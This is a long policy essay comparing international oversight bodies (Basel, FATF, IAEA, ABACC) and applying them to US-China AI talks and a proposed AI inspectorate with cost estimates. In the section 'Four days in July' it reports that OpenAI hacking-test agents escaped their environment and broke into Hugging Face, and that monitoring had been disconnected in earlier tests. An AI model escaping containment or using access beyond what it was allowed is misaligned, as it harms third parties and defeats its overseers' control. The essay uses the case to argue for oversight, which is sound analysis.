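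Peter Knaack, who studies financial regulation, has argued that reformers in Beijing moved quickly because they wanted strict rules to discipline state-controlled banks and to reassure foreign supervisors, whose permission those banks needed to expand abroad. China's good grade covered only the text of the rules. In 2019 the government had to take over Baoshang Bank, whose controlling shareholder had used shell companies to borrow about 150 billion yuan from it and had not repaid the money.

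The FSB gave Chinese banks more time to meet an expensive rule. In 2015 it told the world's largest banks to issue enough debt that investors, instead of taxpayers, would bear the losses if a bank failed. Most had to meet the first threshold in 2019, but banks based in emerging economies, all four of them Chinese at the time, had until 2025.

China did much worse in the FATF. In 2019 assessors led by the IMF rated it substantial on three of the 11 effectiveness outcomes, moderate on four and low on four. Those eight moderate or low grades were one short of the nine that could start the process for the grey list. One of the low grades was for enforcing financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, a sensitive subject because of China's trade with North Korea. The plenary, where China has a seat and decisions need consensus, adopted the report anyway. A few months later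 Xiangmin Liu, an official from China's central bank, became FATF president for a year, while Washington and Beijing were raising tariffs on each other's goods. China has since rewritten its money laundering law, effective January 2025.

China's record fits both theories. Officials kept working together through a trade war, as Slaughter would expect, but the trade war did not change what either government wanted from bank rules.

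### Why the FATF suspended Russia but did not blacklist it

Russia used to be a successful member of the FATF. In its 2019 evaluation it got the highest effectiveness grade for its use of financial intelligence and for prosecuting terrorist financing, and it got no low grades. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the FATF removed it from leadership roles and then from project teams. On 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the invasion began, the FATF suspended Russia's membership. It had never suspended a member before.

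When the FATF suspended Russia's membership, it said the war in Ukraine ran counter to its core principles, which include protecting the security and integrity of the financial system. It also said the war violated the commitment to cooperation and mutual respect under which members had agreed to apply its standards. It did not claim that Russia's controls on money laundering had weakened. Russia's financial intelligence agency called the suspension political and said the country would go on applying the standards.

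Ukraine wanted the FATF to go further and put Russia on the black list. It argued that Russia was buying weapons from Iran and North Korea, both already on the list, and using front companies to get around sanctions. Press reports named China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa among the members that opposed this. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Russia had warned India of consequences for the two countries' defence and energy deals if the FATF listed it. The opponents also had a legal argument, since the lists are meant for countries with weak controls and Russia's grades were better than those of several members. Western sanctions are not FATF standards, and most of the world does not apply them.

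Because the FATF decides by consensus, a few objections were enough to prevent it from listing Russia. Russia cannot attend FATF meetings, but it must still apply the Recommendations and pay its dues. In the regional body for Eurasia, Russian, Chinese and Indian officials continue to evaluate members by the FATF's method. In December 2025 the European Commission added Russia to the EU's own list of high-risk countries, which European banks must follow.

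Drezner's theory explains this outcome better than Slaughter's. Russian officials had worked with their FATF colleagues for 20 years, but they still lost their seat. China and India still wanted to do business with Russia, so the FATF could not put Russia on its black list. Other financial bodies acted similarly. The BIS suspended Russia's central bank in March 2022, and Russian officials stay away from the FSB.

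### Nuclear scientists who tested together

Superpower rivals have also worked together on nuclear weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any weapon underground with a yield of more than 150 kilotons. Each estimated the size of the other's tests from the seismic waves they caused, with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants depend on the rock. Commonly used values are 3.92 and 0.81 for the American site in Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials had corrected for part of this difference by the 1980s, but they still accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the agreement.

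In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it advanced, and they calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. Both sides also recorded the seismic waves, so they could compare the methods on the same event. They used equipment designed to keep the measurements from revealing how the bomb worked. Two years later the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force, and it included these measurement methods.

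After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to improve the protection of nuclear material in Russia. The United States paid for much of the fencing, the detectors and the record-keeping systems. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory and began visiting his Russian counterparts in 1992, later titled a collection of the participants' accounts *Doomed to Cooperate*. The work continued through the Kosovo war of 1999 and the war in Georgia in 2008, but in December 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Russian officials told the Americans that most of it would end.

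American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in 1995 and demonstrated controls on nuclear material together in Beijing in 1998. The next year a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped. The two countries did not open a joint training centre for nuclear security in Beijing until 2016.

### When peer work among rivals has lasted

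Cooperation lasted longest where each side was safer if the other did its job well. A failing Chinese bank can hurt American banks, and in the 1990s badly guarded Russian plutonium was a danger to everyone. It also helped that officials could limit what they revealed. Basel assessors read published rules and summary figures, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the size of each other's nuclear explosions without learning how the bombs were designed.

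Most of the breaks in cooperation had causes outside the field, such as an invasion, an annexation or a spy scandal. Good relations between specialists did not prevent them, though they may have made it easier to start again. Military talks between the United States and China follow this pattern. China suspended several of them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed after the two presidents met in November 2023. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and that another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters. The two sides are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but differences within the US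 administration have slowed it.

Cooperation between rivals can also weaken when one side pays for it. The United States designed and paid for much of the Russian work, and by the 2010s Moscow disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. China, by contrast, is a full member of the Basel Committee, where it reviews other members and is reviewed itself.

### What is different about AI

Bank supervisors have roughly equivalent jobs in every country, but the officials who test AI do not. America's CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, can only advise companies. White House security officials can also intervene, as they did over the British tests. In China the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet, can require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and many of the risks companies must check for involve political content. American and Chinese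 testers might therefore share some technical training but answer to very different superiors.

Test results are also harder to share. If a test shows that a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the result describes a weapon as well as a danger. It would show a rival what the other side can do, and perhaps where the rival's own networks are vulnerable. Testing methods are safer to exchange, although a method for getting the best performance out of a model can also help developers. American and Chinese testers could follow the example of 1988 and compare their scores on the same open-weight model, which would reveal little about either side's most advanced systems.

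The most serious difference is that both governments want to lead in AI. American banks gain little from a crisis in Chinese banks, but many officials in Washington would welcome a slowdown in Chinese AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

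The two governments still share some interests, such as not mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the OpenAI agents that had broken into websites by themselves. If such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. Both governments would benefit from a way to explain such an accident, whichever of them has the better models.

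### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, without agreeing on a second round. New talks began in Manhattan in September 2026, when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to a Chinese delegation. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Bessent's counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side of the trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as part of consultations on trade. Economic negotiators are therefore in charge of the talks, and the agencies that test models have no announced role.

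Days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "super intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while China calls it a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

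The United States and China also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

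玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a more practical agenda. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report one. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin on 24 November that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

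Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

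| Subject | What the governments announced | What was still open in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | A first round in September and another by the end of November | What the second round achieved |
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to set one up | Which incidents count, who answers and how fast |
| Military decisions | Bessent: a human in every major operation. China: AI under human control | What counts as "major", how much human involvement is enough, and who checks |
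| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of good practice | Which agencies would take part, and whether they would share any results |

The talks have survived a spy scandal. In November the chief executive of an American chip company resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump did not raise the matter with Xi. A spy scandal in 1999 ended the exchanges between the nuclear laboratories, but this time both presidents wanted the talks to continue, and the talks had not yet exposed any secrets.

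China does not belong to the network of ten institutes that compare their testing methods. Its rough counterpart to those institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities and research institutes launched in Paris in February 2025. China has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai. In Drezner's terms, the network and the Chinese group could come to follow rival standards, although neither has any binding rules yet. So far, most of China's technical contact with American testers has been at scientific conferences and in private meetings of researchers.

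Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the second round of their dialogue for 27 November. By early December neither appeared to have published an outcome, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days at the G20 summit in Miami.

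## Which AI oversight jobs could a network do, and which need inspectors?

American and Chinese officials have agreed to report AI incidents to each other but have not said who would check the reports. Other governments, along with scientists and researchers, have published plans for an international body that might do so. The plans differ mostly over whether its staff would ever inspect companies and how to get reluctant governments to comply.

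### Certify the regulator and leave companies to it

The most detailed plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an organisation that would certify countries' regulators and leave the regulators to oversee companies, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. To earn a certificate, a country would have to license:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations
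- firms that train models on that scale
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips

The size limits fit together:

training time = calculations ÷ (chips × useful calculations per chip per second)

A leading chip of 2023 did roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days. A data centre just above the 1,000-chip limit would therefore need about a month to train a model that requires a licence. Developers have long since passed 10²⁴, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to keep adjusting the number.

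Trade restrictions would make governments comply. Certified countries would refuse products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and could stop selling them chips. To be certified, a country would have to write these bans into its own law. Punishment would therefore be automatic unless governments agreed to waive it, whereas under most agreements they must decide to punish a member that cheats. Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme could collapse if one or two large markets left, and that software is harder to stop at a border than goods.

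The plan requires a regulator to certify, and American developers don't have one yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might settle on something like FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by them. If they did, an international certifier would have to decide whether a regulator paid by the companies it oversees is independent enough.

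Trager and colleagues borrowed much of this from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines, so a small state that wants flights to New York has a good reason to improve its inspectors' work.

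The newsletter Regroup Playbook made the case for an "ICAO for AI" in the autumn of 2026. At the 1944 Chicago conference that led to ICAO, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, while the United States wanted open competition. They never really settled that dispute, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. An AI body could likewise write safety rules and leave export controls and access to chips to separate deals. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a foreign airliner has to land where local officials can inspect it, while a company can serve foreign users from a data centre at home.

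### A stability board, a call and a letter

In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes it as a counterpart to the Financial Stability Board that would look for weaknesses and coordinate the response to a crisis. It would work alongside a scientific panel like the IPCC and an arms-control regime between the United States, China and their largest technology companies. The arms-control regime would verify chips and data centres, so even Bremmer and Suleyman did not expect the board to check facts on site.

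Canada's government has taken up the idea and extended it to testing, though the FSB has never tested a bank. Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September 2026 that a "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December Solomon called the need for a board urgent but would not say whether it would be created, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports.

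The leaders of Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other leaders, published a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

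Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call for oversight binds nobody and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. More than 30 countries have since backed the call. So far, the only pressure on governments to comply is concern about which countries they are seen to side with.

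The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 is narrower and easier to act on. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities on air-gapped computers, which are cut off from outside networks, until there are safer ways to connect them. An international body would write the containment standards and keep a registry of failures. Developers would have to report each failure, and the body would eventually make it public.

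Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as a sign of existential danger. Even if he is right, that supports this proposal, since other industries deal with bad engineering through containment standards and failure reports.

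### The case against a central overseer

The strongest dissent comes from Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. He supports the Finnish and Norwegian demands for testing and reporting but doubts the need for a new institution. He argues that nobody runs the internet as a whole because separate organisations manage its technical standards, addresses and names.

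Komaitis's best example is internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. An American coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them founded FIRST, a forum for exchanging warnings. Komaitis wants AI institutes to grow in the same way. Accreditation would show that an institute can handle dangerous models securely, and tests would give comparable results in London and Nairobi.

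Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, but he understates how much this matters. FIRST works because the victim of an attack has the evidence and wants help. With an unreleased AI model, the company that built it has the evidence and may not want anyone else to see it. Komaitis asks for "pathways to controlled model access" but doesn't say who would compel a company to provide them.

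At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of dangerous capabilities while keeping today's applications available. Such an agreement would need the most checking, because a government that cheated could gain a lead while the others complied.

A former OECD official argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can found a body quickly when they want to, as they did with the FATF in 1989. Keeping one together is harder. The article describes how the 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax broke down once the United States withdrew, and every plan for AI oversight is at least as vulnerable to a US decision.

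### How the IAEA relies on other inspectors

The national records that IAEA inspectors start from rest on measurements by each plant's operator. For each plant and period the agency works out:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result should be close to zero, within the error of the instruments. Inspectors test the figures behind it by measuring a random sample of items. The number they need is approximately:

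sample = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that would have to be missing for the loss to matter, and β is the highest chance of missing a theft that the agency will accept. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so a thief would need four cans. Inspectors would have to check 88 of the 200 cans to have a 90% chance of catching the theft.

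In the European Union, Euratom, the European nuclear community, does part of the IAEA's inspection work. It dates from 1957, and its inspectors work for the European Commission and have access to civil nuclear sites in every member state. Since 1992 Euratom and the IAEA have shared instruments and planned inspections together, although the IAEA still has to reach its own conclusions.

The Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC, is closer to a network body. Both countries had built uranium enrichment plants without international checks, and each worried about the other. In 1991 they created ABACC, which has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and draws on roughly a hundred inspectors, whom the two national nuclear authorities lend to it one mission at a time. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well.

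Lent staff can do real inspections if each side sends its people to the other's sites. This was easier for Argentina and Brazil because both had already decided they didn't want the bomb, and because their nuclear programmes were similar in size, so each revealed about as much as it learned.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed that inspectors could check the flow of uranium through the plant without a full view of the machines. An AI inspector would need a similar arrangement, since a company's training methods are worth at least as much to a rival as a centrifuge design.

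### What Iraq hid from its inspectors

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors went to its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. As late as 1990 they found all the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones the inspectors used to visit.

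A defector and American satellites exposed Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors had not found by checking accounts of nuclear material. The defector described the programme, and the satellites spotted unfamiliar disc-shaped objects that turned out to be parts of electromagnetic separators, which use a method the United States had given up after the Second World War. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to make a weapon, between two inspection visits, from the reactor fuel that inspectors did check.

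The earlier inspections had been accurate about the material they covered, but in practice the agency had checked only what Iraq declared. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites and use governments' intelligence. The Additional Protocol of 1997 went further, with broader declarations, access at short notice and swabs that can detect traces of uranium. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

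An AI body that certified regulators or visited registered data centres would start with the same blind spot and would need sources of information like the satellites and the defector.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Outsiders can get some of the information that oversight needs. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model draws as much power as a city, and its cooling equipment and substations are visible to satellites. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so their sales records give a rough idea of who has computing power. Anyone can test a published model. But outsiders cannot see which model a data centre is training, how a company uses a model internally before release, or the results of the company's own tests.

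The table applies four questions to eight jobs an AI body might do.

| Job | Who holds the evidence | Would anyone notice a false report? | How soon is an answer needed? | Who could withhold access? | Best suited to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Researchers, mostly in public; companies | Usually, since others can read the same papers | Months | Companies, for unpublished work | Network |
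| Setting standards | Testers and companies | Yes, since a weak standard is there for all to read | Months | Companies, for technical knowledge | Network |
| Review of national regulators | The regulator | For its laws, yes; for its enforcement, seldom | A year | The government under review | Network |
| Incident registry | The developer; sometimes a victim | Only if there is a victim who speaks up | Hours or days | The developer | Network, with a legal duty to report |
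| Model testing | The developer | Only if someone else tests the same model | Weeks | The developer and its government | Network, with a legal right of access |
| Checks on computing power | Chip makers and data centres | Partly, from sales, power use and satellite images | Weeks | The operator and its government | Inspectors, using national records |
| Site inspection | The company | Rarely | Days | The host government | Inspectors |
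| Emergency response | The developer, the victim and cloud companies | Soon, because the damage continues | Hours | The developer | Network of national teams |

The two scientific panels on AI already do the first of these jobs with borrowed experts, and an inspectorate could add only information that companies keep private. Setting standards also suits a network. Trager and colleagues see one risk, since a body needs to understand the newest training methods to write good rules and could then leak them. They think the danger is real but easy to exaggerate, because many tests, such as those for bias, reveal little about how a model works.

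Peer review of regulators would share the FATF's faults, including its dependence on what a government chooses to show. Peer review should be more manageable for AI, because only a few countries have frontier developers. Small states could avoid the cost of building a regulator by asking the international body to monitor their firms for them, as Trager and colleagues suggest.

### Four days in July

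A registry would have to cope with incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the company. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters) reconstructs the timeline.

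| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 | The agents first try to escape, according to two people familiar with the case |
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face and move through its systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the break-in |
| About 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents, and the two companies first speak |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. dpa-AFX counts more than 1,200 agents in the swarm, though METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August that only about 700 had joined the attack.

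Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools, and that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack. But the company could not tell which model was behind the agents, or even whether it was open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents describes the attack in its 20 July entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), but does not name the developer, which only OpenAI's own records could identify.

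A duty to report would not have helped by itself, since OpenAI could not report something it had not noticed. A registry could have helped by passing questions to developers. If Hugging Face had sent it the technical traces of the attack on 13 July, and every large developer had been obliged to search its logs for them within a day, OpenAI might have found its agents before Hugging Face went public. This needs a handful of staff, a list of contacts and a law in each developer's country, but no on-site inspections.

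When an incident has no victim, a registry depends on the developer's honesty. Aviation has dealt with this by using reports to prevent accidents. Regroup Playbook explains that pilots and airlines can report mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence. AI companies would probably report more on those terms. Some incidents would also take longer to become public, which is hard to reconcile with the scientists' demand for eventual publication.

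Emergency response also suits a network, for the reasons Komaitis gives. Hugging Face was the first to see the attack and had contained it before any outside body could have sent help. An international body can help by agreeing on procedures in advance. When a network fault disrupted American radar and radio links in the autumn of 2026, controllers landed more than 3,500 aircraft in about four hours by following standing procedures. AI developers have no comparable procedure for when to shut down a swarm of agents or whom to call in another country.

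### Where borrowed staff are not enough

Model testing is the hardest job to assign to either a network or inspectors. National institutes have the skills, but the White House's block on British testers in September showed that a government can easily cut off their access. An international inspectorate would face the same obstacle. Trager and colleagues expect that if an international body examined the most advanced firms directly, the firms' techniques would probably spread, and they note that states are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA. Testing could stay with a network if developers' home countries passed laws guaranteeing access to at least one foreign institute. That institute might work in the home institute's secure rooms so that the model never left the country.

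Computing power is better suited to outside checking, because chips are physical objects. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of advanced chips, each with its own number. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 chips and its operator has secretly moved 1,000 of them, enough to train a model above the 10²⁴ limit elsewhere in about a month. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to check only about 230 chips at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

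Finding a missing chip is easier than finding out what the remaining chips are computing. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over the training history, and a checker would rerun random pieces of it to see if the fingerprints matched. No government has tried this at the scale of a frontier model. The registry would also miss smuggled chips and chips made in countries outside the scheme, just as the IAEA's accounts missed Iraq's separators.

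Site inspection has no good substitute when a regulator needs to know whether a company's containment works. According to the Reuters article, monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests of the OpenAI models. A regulator that read OpenAI's written procedures would not have discovered the disconnections, but an inspector with access to the test environment might have. The agents also escaped during a test, long before any release, so testing a finished model would have come too late.

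Inspectors still need a government's consent. When the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ABACC suggests that rivals are more willing to accept inspectors if their own nationals get equal access in return. American and Chinese officials are far from agreeing to such an exchange, so for now the realistic option is national inspectors accompanied by experts from friendly countries.

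### One training run in a mixed design

Suppose a developer in a member country plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations on 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The run would take about 145 days.

Before a training run starts, the developer gives its national regulator the location, the number of chips, the planned calculations and a plan for containing the model. The regulator passes the location and size to an international secretariat and keeps the rest.

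During the run, a team of international inspectors and experts on loan visits the data centre. They check a sample of chip numbers, read sealed electricity meters and look at the containment. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, the site should consume about 490 gigawatt-hours over the run. A much higher figure would suggest that the site is using more chips than the developer declared.

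The home country's institute then tests the finished model for two to four months, and an institute from another member repeats some of the tests without seeing the first results. The secretariat publishes whether the checks took place and whether the two institutes agreed. The national regulator decides whether the model can be released. If the home government keeps the second institute out, the secretariat can only report that, unless the members have tied trade to certification.

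The cost estimate counts national work as well as the international budget, like the earlier estimates for the IPCC and the FATF. A person-year costs EUR 150,000 in the low case and EUR 300,000 in the high case, about twice the rates for FATF work, because people who can test AI models can also work for AI companies. A working year has 220 days. The numbers of people and days are all assumptions.

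| Part of one training run | Low case | High case | EUR thousand, low | EUR thousand, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | 2 people for 3 months | 6 people for 6 months | 75 | 900 |
| Data centre visits | 2 visits by 4 people, 11 days each; EUR 3,000 a trip | 6 visits by 6 people, 11 days each; EUR 5,000 a trip | 84 | 720 |
| Meters, seals and secure computers | A lump sum | A lump sum | 200 | 2,000 |
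| Home institute's tests | 10 people for 2 months; EUR 100,000 of computing | 30 people for 4 months; EUR 1 million of computing | 350 | 4,000 |
| Second institute's tests | 6 people for 1 month | 10 people for 3 months | 75 | 750 |
| International secretariat | Half a person-year | 2 person-years | 75 | 600 |
| Total | | | 859 | 8,970 |

Overseeing one run would therefore cost between EUR 0.9 million and EUR 9 million. The largest item is the home institute's work, for which EUR 4 million is a plausible upper figure. It can be checked roughly against Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested about 12 models a year. If the institute spent its whole budget on testing, each model would cost about $7 million, but it also does a great deal of other work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2024 that a model then in training cost about $1 billion, so even the high case would add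 only about 1%.

The yearly cost depends on how many runs qualify. The next table uses 10 runs for the low case and 20 for the high case, and adds the jobs that continue even when nobody is training a model.

| Part of the system | Assumptions, low and high | EUR million a year, low | EUR million a year, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 or 20 runs at the costs above | 8.6 | 179.4 |
| Scientific panel | 100 experts for 10% or 20% of the year; 10 or 20 staff | 3.0 | 12.0 |
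| Standards | 10 institutes with 2 or 5 people each | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Reviews of regulators | 4 a year at the cost of an FATF evaluation | 4.1 | 24.7 |
| Incident registry and emergency desk | 10 or 30 people | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Visits to other large data centres | 50 sites once a year by 3 people, or 200 sites twice a year by 4 | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| Total | | 21.8 | 272.1 |

The desk has to be staffed at night and at weekends. Covering one post for every hour of the year takes 8,760 hours, and an employee works about 1,600, so each post needs five or six people.

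If the international body employed the inspectors, the desk and the secretariats and bought the equipment, its budget would be between about EUR 9 million and EUR 115 million, and national agencies would pay the rest. Much of that range comes from the meters, seals and secure computers, which cost EUR 2 million a year in the low case and EUR 40 million in the high one. Nobody knows which equipment figure is closer, because nobody has yet built equipment that two rival governments would both trust inside the same data centre.
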